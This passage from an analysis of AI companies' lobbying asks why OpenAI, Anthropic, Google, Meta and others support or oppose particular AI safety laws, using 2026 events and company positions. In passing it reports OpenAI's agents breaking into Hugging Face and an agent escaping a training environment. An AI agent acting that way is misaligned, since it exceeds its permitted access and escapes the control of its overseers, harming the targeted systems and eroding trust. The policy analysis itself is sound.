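Fortune (2026) reported that Cohere would be worth about $20 billion after merging with the German company Aleph Alpha. None of the thresholds depends on a company's valuation, so this figure doesn't determine whether the rules would cover Cohere.

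So the thresholds would cover the proposing companies' closest rivals, most of which are also proposing companies, and exempt the start-ups that Sacks and others want to protect. In the gain condition, this removes most of the profit a large developer could expect to take from small ones. A company that has just passed $500 million in revenue would be the most exposed, because the $20 million audit would cost it 4% of its revenue, 20 times the share a company with $10 billion in revenue would pay.

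Exempting small developers has a drawback, however. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long warned about smaller models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards.

The exemption also doesn't answer Gomez's question about who writes the rules. But when a cartel limits what it produces, its customers lose and companies outside it usually gain, so his word "cartel" doesn't describe the harm he has in mind. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic slowed down and Cohere didn't have to, Cohere could catch up. It would lose only if the standards also applied to it or customers came to demand them.

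Cohere has its own commercial interest in the dispute, though that doesn't make Gomez wrong about credit ratings. *Cohere sees "huge" inbound after the US blocks Anthropic's latest models* (Riehl, 2026) reported that demand for Cohere's products rose when the US government restricted Anthropic's, and that Cohere markets itself as an alternative to American suppliers.

### Assurance that the law binds rivals too

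A company that slows down alone loses customers to rivals that don't, but a law that slows them all down removes most of that loss. Companies are therefore likely to ask legislators for stricter limits than they are willing to adopt alone.

Amodei's proposed speed limit fits this closely, because he wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days and Anthropic has voluntarily promised only 14. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," he wrote. On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people and argued that without shared rules cautious companies would fall behind, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

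Antitrust law gives companies another reason to want legislation. Competitors that agree to hold back a product risk prosecution. Felstead (2025) argues that this risk may deter AI companies from cooperating on safety even when doing so is clearly beneficial.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) formally models a company that develops general-purpose AI and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. In the model, suitable standards for both work as a commitment mechanism and make the AI safer and more capable than it would be without regulation. Weak rules for the specialist alone can make the AI less safe. This result counts against the argument, made by Google and Microsoft's lobby groups in Europe, that duties should fall on the businesses that use an AI model. The findings apply less to OpenAI and Anthropic, which are rivals rather than supplier and customer.

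The Massachusetts bill is the best evidence against this explanation. Its requirement for evaluations every 120 days would have applied to all the leading developers, so no company would have fallen behind by complying. If OpenAI and Google needed only assurance that their rivals would be bound too, they should have supported the bill, but they opposed it. They must have objected to the duty itself, or to having a state impose it.

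An American law also doesn't assure companies that China will accept the same limits. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei conceding that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead. A company can also use its rivals as an excuse by promising to accept a limit once everyone else does, which doesn't restrict it until the law exists.

### A bill's distance from enactment

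The expected cost to a company of supporting a bill depends on how much its support changes the bill's chance of passing. Suppose a licensing law would cost a developer $1 billion. If the law is far from passing and the developer's support makes it 0.1 percentage points more likely, the expected cost of that support is $1 million. If the legislature is evenly split and the support makes the law 10 points more likely, the expected cost is $100 million. The cost falls again once the bill is almost certain to pass, because support can then do little to change the outcome.

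Companies should therefore be generous about distant ideas and settled bills, and guarded about everything in between. OpenAI has followed this pattern more closely than any other company:

- **Distant ideas:** It favoured licences in 2023, when no American bill would have created them. In June 2026 it proposed regular technical assessments under a federal system that did not yet exist.
- **Live bills:** It opposed SB 1047 in 2024, lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 and objected to the Massachusetts evaluations in 2026.
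- **Settled bills:** It endorsed four California bills in September 2026, after the legislature had passed them all.

The shared limits that Altman and Brockman proposed are among the distant ideas. They suggested measuring a model's progress by its perplexity, a score of how well it predicts text. Constantin found that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

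Microsoft also fits this pattern. In 2023 it proposed outside testing as part of a licensing system that the United States was not close to adopting. At the same time, it asked European governments to remove outside experts from a law they were about to finish.

Anthropic fits the pattern less well, because it endorsed SB 53 in the days before the final vote and supported the Massachusetts bill while legislators could still change it. But its leaked draft bill does fit. In June, Amodei wrote that the release of unsafe models "should be blocked or reversed", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*. Yet when Anthropic's staff drafted a bill that Congress might pass, they made it very hard to block a model.

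OpenAI's endorsement of the Illinois audits is an exception in its own record, because the bill was not yet law.

### Political climate and events

Meckling (2015), in *Oppose, Support, or Hedge?*, argued that businesses' response to environmental regulation depends on who will bear the costs and how much regulatory pressure the businesses feel. A company that expects a rule to hurt it may oppose the rule while pressure is low, then support a version it can tolerate once regulation looks unavoidable. In the gain condition, pressure raises W, the value of avoiding something worse.

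The pressure on AI companies rose sharply in 2026. The table sets the main events beside their changes of position.

| 2026 | Events | Company positions |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic restricts the release of Mythos, a model able to find thousands of software flaws by itself; the White House then considers reviewing models before release | – |
| May | – | OpenAI endorses Illinois' mandatory audits (reported 20 May) |
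| June | Washington bars people who aren't US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable (12 June) | OpenAI and Anthropic publish plans for mandatory federal duties |
| June–July | Washington intervenes over OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis proposes an industry-funded standards body |
| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | OpenAI tells states to keep to three core duties (15 July) |
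| August | OpenAI discloses that its model Astra may be dangerously good at cyberattacks | OpenAI asks California for stricter rules but opposes the Massachusetts evaluations |
| September | OpenAI confirms the danger level and cites early evidence that AI is speeding up AI research | OpenAI endorses four California bills (9 September); Amodei calls for slower progress (12 September) |
| November | Democrats win both houses of Congress; Anthropic says it has met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress (10 November) | Anthropic pauses releases of new advanced models; Anthropic and OpenAI both call for new limits (30 November) |

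CSIS dates the government's moves from April to June, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes the intervention over GPT-5.6.

The restrictions on releases gave companies a practical reason to want a law, because they showed that officials could restrict a product at short notice even without a statute. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that executives who had backed Donald Trump's deregulation now thought his improvised crackdown was worse than anything Joe Biden had proposed. Suppose a model earns $500 million a month and has a 10% chance of being off the market for two months. The expected loss is $100 million, five times the cost of the audit in the earlier example, so a company would gladly pay for the audit if it came with predictable rules.

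Anthropic's leaked draft would have protected developers by letting only one court suspend a model. By then, Anthropic had already lost access to customers abroad under an order that no court had reviewed in advance.

OpenAI endorsed the Illinois audits before its agents attacked Hugging Face and before Washington restricted any model's release, so neither event can explain the endorsement. The June plans also came out too early for the attack to explain them. The first restriction came only a few weeks before the plans, which probably took longer than that to write. The release of Mythos in April could have influenced both the endorsement and the plans, because the White House began to consider reviewing models soon afterward.

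The break-in explains more of what OpenAI did in August, because the rules it asked California for closely match what went wrong in July. But OpenAI opposed the Massachusetts evaluations that same month. The incident seems to have changed OpenAI's position on particular duties but not on state regulation in general.

Amodei attributed his change of mind in September to the Hugging Face attack and to AI speeding up its own development, which he dated in his first essay to roughly the summer. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time. This explanation is coherent, but the evidence of faster research built up over months, so it has no single date to compare with the company's decisions.

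Political pressure was also growing. Amodei published his September essay 52 days before the midterm elections, while members of Congress were asking to stay in session to act on AI. Elon Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed the essay's direction within nine hours. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown with terms set by others. Senator Bernie Sanders, for example, wanted to make the most advanced AI illegal.

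Seventeen days after calling for restraint, the companies accepted the much milder terms the administration was willing to ask for. On 29 September, six of them signed an accord at the White House on voluntary internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

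Curi (2026) reported in *Washington's message to AI execs* that Washington was losing all patience with AI leaders by late October. The election then changed who would write the rules. Anthropic's staff last edited the draft bill, which would have broadly overridden state laws, five weeks before the election. Parekh linked the idea of federal rules as "a floor, not a ceiling" to the Democratic victory, and Amodei backed such a floor in December. The new Congress may have made that position easier to take, but the angry reaction to the leaked draft may have as well.

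The political climate and events can explain why several companies moved in the same direction at once, but not why the companies differ. Meta saw the same restrictions, break-in and election as OpenAI, and it still rejects review of models before release.

### Business model and open weights

The same rule can burden some companies more than others. A requirement to test a model before release delays a closed developer, but for an open developer it may also determine whether the model's weights can be published at all. A business-model explanation therefore predicts that open developers will resist such requirements more than closed ones.

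Meta's record fits this pattern. It opposed restrictions on open models in 2024, export controls on their weights in 2025 and review before release in 2026. Anthropic, which keeps its models closed, proposed export limits on some weights. In July 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, organised a letter supporting open-weight models. The industry's biggest companies signed it, except Anthropic, according to *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* (Nichols, 2026). Nvidia also has an interest in open models, because everyone who runs one needs chips.

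This explanation predicts which side a company takes on weights, chips and cloud computing well, but predicts its view of audits much less well. Google keeps its best models closed, as Anthropic does, yet it opposed the Massachusetts evaluations that Anthropic supported. OpenAI's position on mandatory testing changed far more between 2025 and 2026 than its business did.

Dependence on AI could make a company more or less willing to propose rules that bind itself. A delayed model hurts Anthropic and OpenAI more than it hurts Google, but so would an AI disaster that turned the public against the technology. Vipra and Korinek point out that producers in a concentrated market may take better account of safety risks because they are under less pressure to release products quickly. Concentration would therefore make a leading developer more willing to accept a rule, but also more eager to stay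 in the lead. Karpf noted that Anthropic was advertising a potential market of $30 trillion while it called for restraint.

### Sincere belief about risk

The people who run these companies may think that AI is dangerous. If they do, V includes more than profit, and a company may support a rule that leaves it poorer. A company whose leaders sincerely believe this would be expected to take costly steps that nobody requires, and to ask for the same things in private as in public.

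Sacks proposed a similar test in September. In the post that Berkowitz quotes, he challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily and said that if they didn't, he would take their appeals as an attempt at regulatory capture or an election stunt.

OpenAI said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a training environment. Anthropic delayed the training of its next model and paused the general release of new advanced ones. When Amodei published his second essay, Sacks still called the plan regulatory capture, though by his own test these actions should have made him less confident of that. OpenAI's pause is weaker evidence against regulatory capture than Anthropic's actions, because any company might stop to investigate after losing control of an agent.

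Anthropic's opposition to the freeze on state laws in 2025 is also hard to explain by profit alone. But companies appear less willing to bind themselves in private documents. Anthropic's leaked draft was more lenient than its public plan, and OpenAI asked only for regulatory relief in its 2022 paper to European officials.

Believing that AI is dangerous also doesn't determine which policy a company prefers. A company that fears AI may want a law that slows everyone down, or it may want to stay ahead of less careful competitors and resist anything that gets in the way. Anthropic has made both arguments. In February 2026 it cited the danger from careless rivals to justify dropping its promise to pause, and in September it cited the danger from AI itself to justify slowing down.

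Sincerity can also benefit a company. In the second essay, Amodei wrote that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. A self-binding promise may therefore attract talented staff as well as reduce risk, so an outsider can't tell which of the two the company had in mind.

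Staff who worry about safety may also put pressure on their leaders, which would give even a chief executive who doesn't share their fears a reason to act on them. VandeHei and Allen relayed a report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their companies' most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones.

### Too few companies for seven explanations

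Seven causes, each present or absent, can combine in 128 ways. The six main companies can show at most six of those combinations at a time, so no statistical method could measure how much each cause matters.

The causes are also hard to separate. Anthropic keeps its models closed, sells little besides AI, has leaders who have written about AI risk for years, and has fought with the Trump administration. When it proposes a stricter rule than Google does, any of these differences could be the reason. Following one company over time doesn't solve the problem, because between May and September 2026 alone, OpenAI went through a government restriction, a serious security incident, a jump in its models' abilities and an election campaign.

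One cause can also produce others. The Hugging Face break-in may have changed what OpenAI's leaders believed, what its staff would tolerate and what legislators were likely to pass, and each of those changes could have affected the company's position.

Assurance and raising rivals' costs are especially hard to tell apart as motives, because either would lead a company to ask for a law that binds its competitors. The best available clue is how the company's proposal treats smaller developers. A company that wanted only assurance would have no reason to burden developers too small to threaten it, and both June plans exempt smaller developers from their heaviest duties. But OpenAI and Anthropic also knew that legislators would probably insist on an exemption, because California, New York and Illinois had all included one in their laws or bills.
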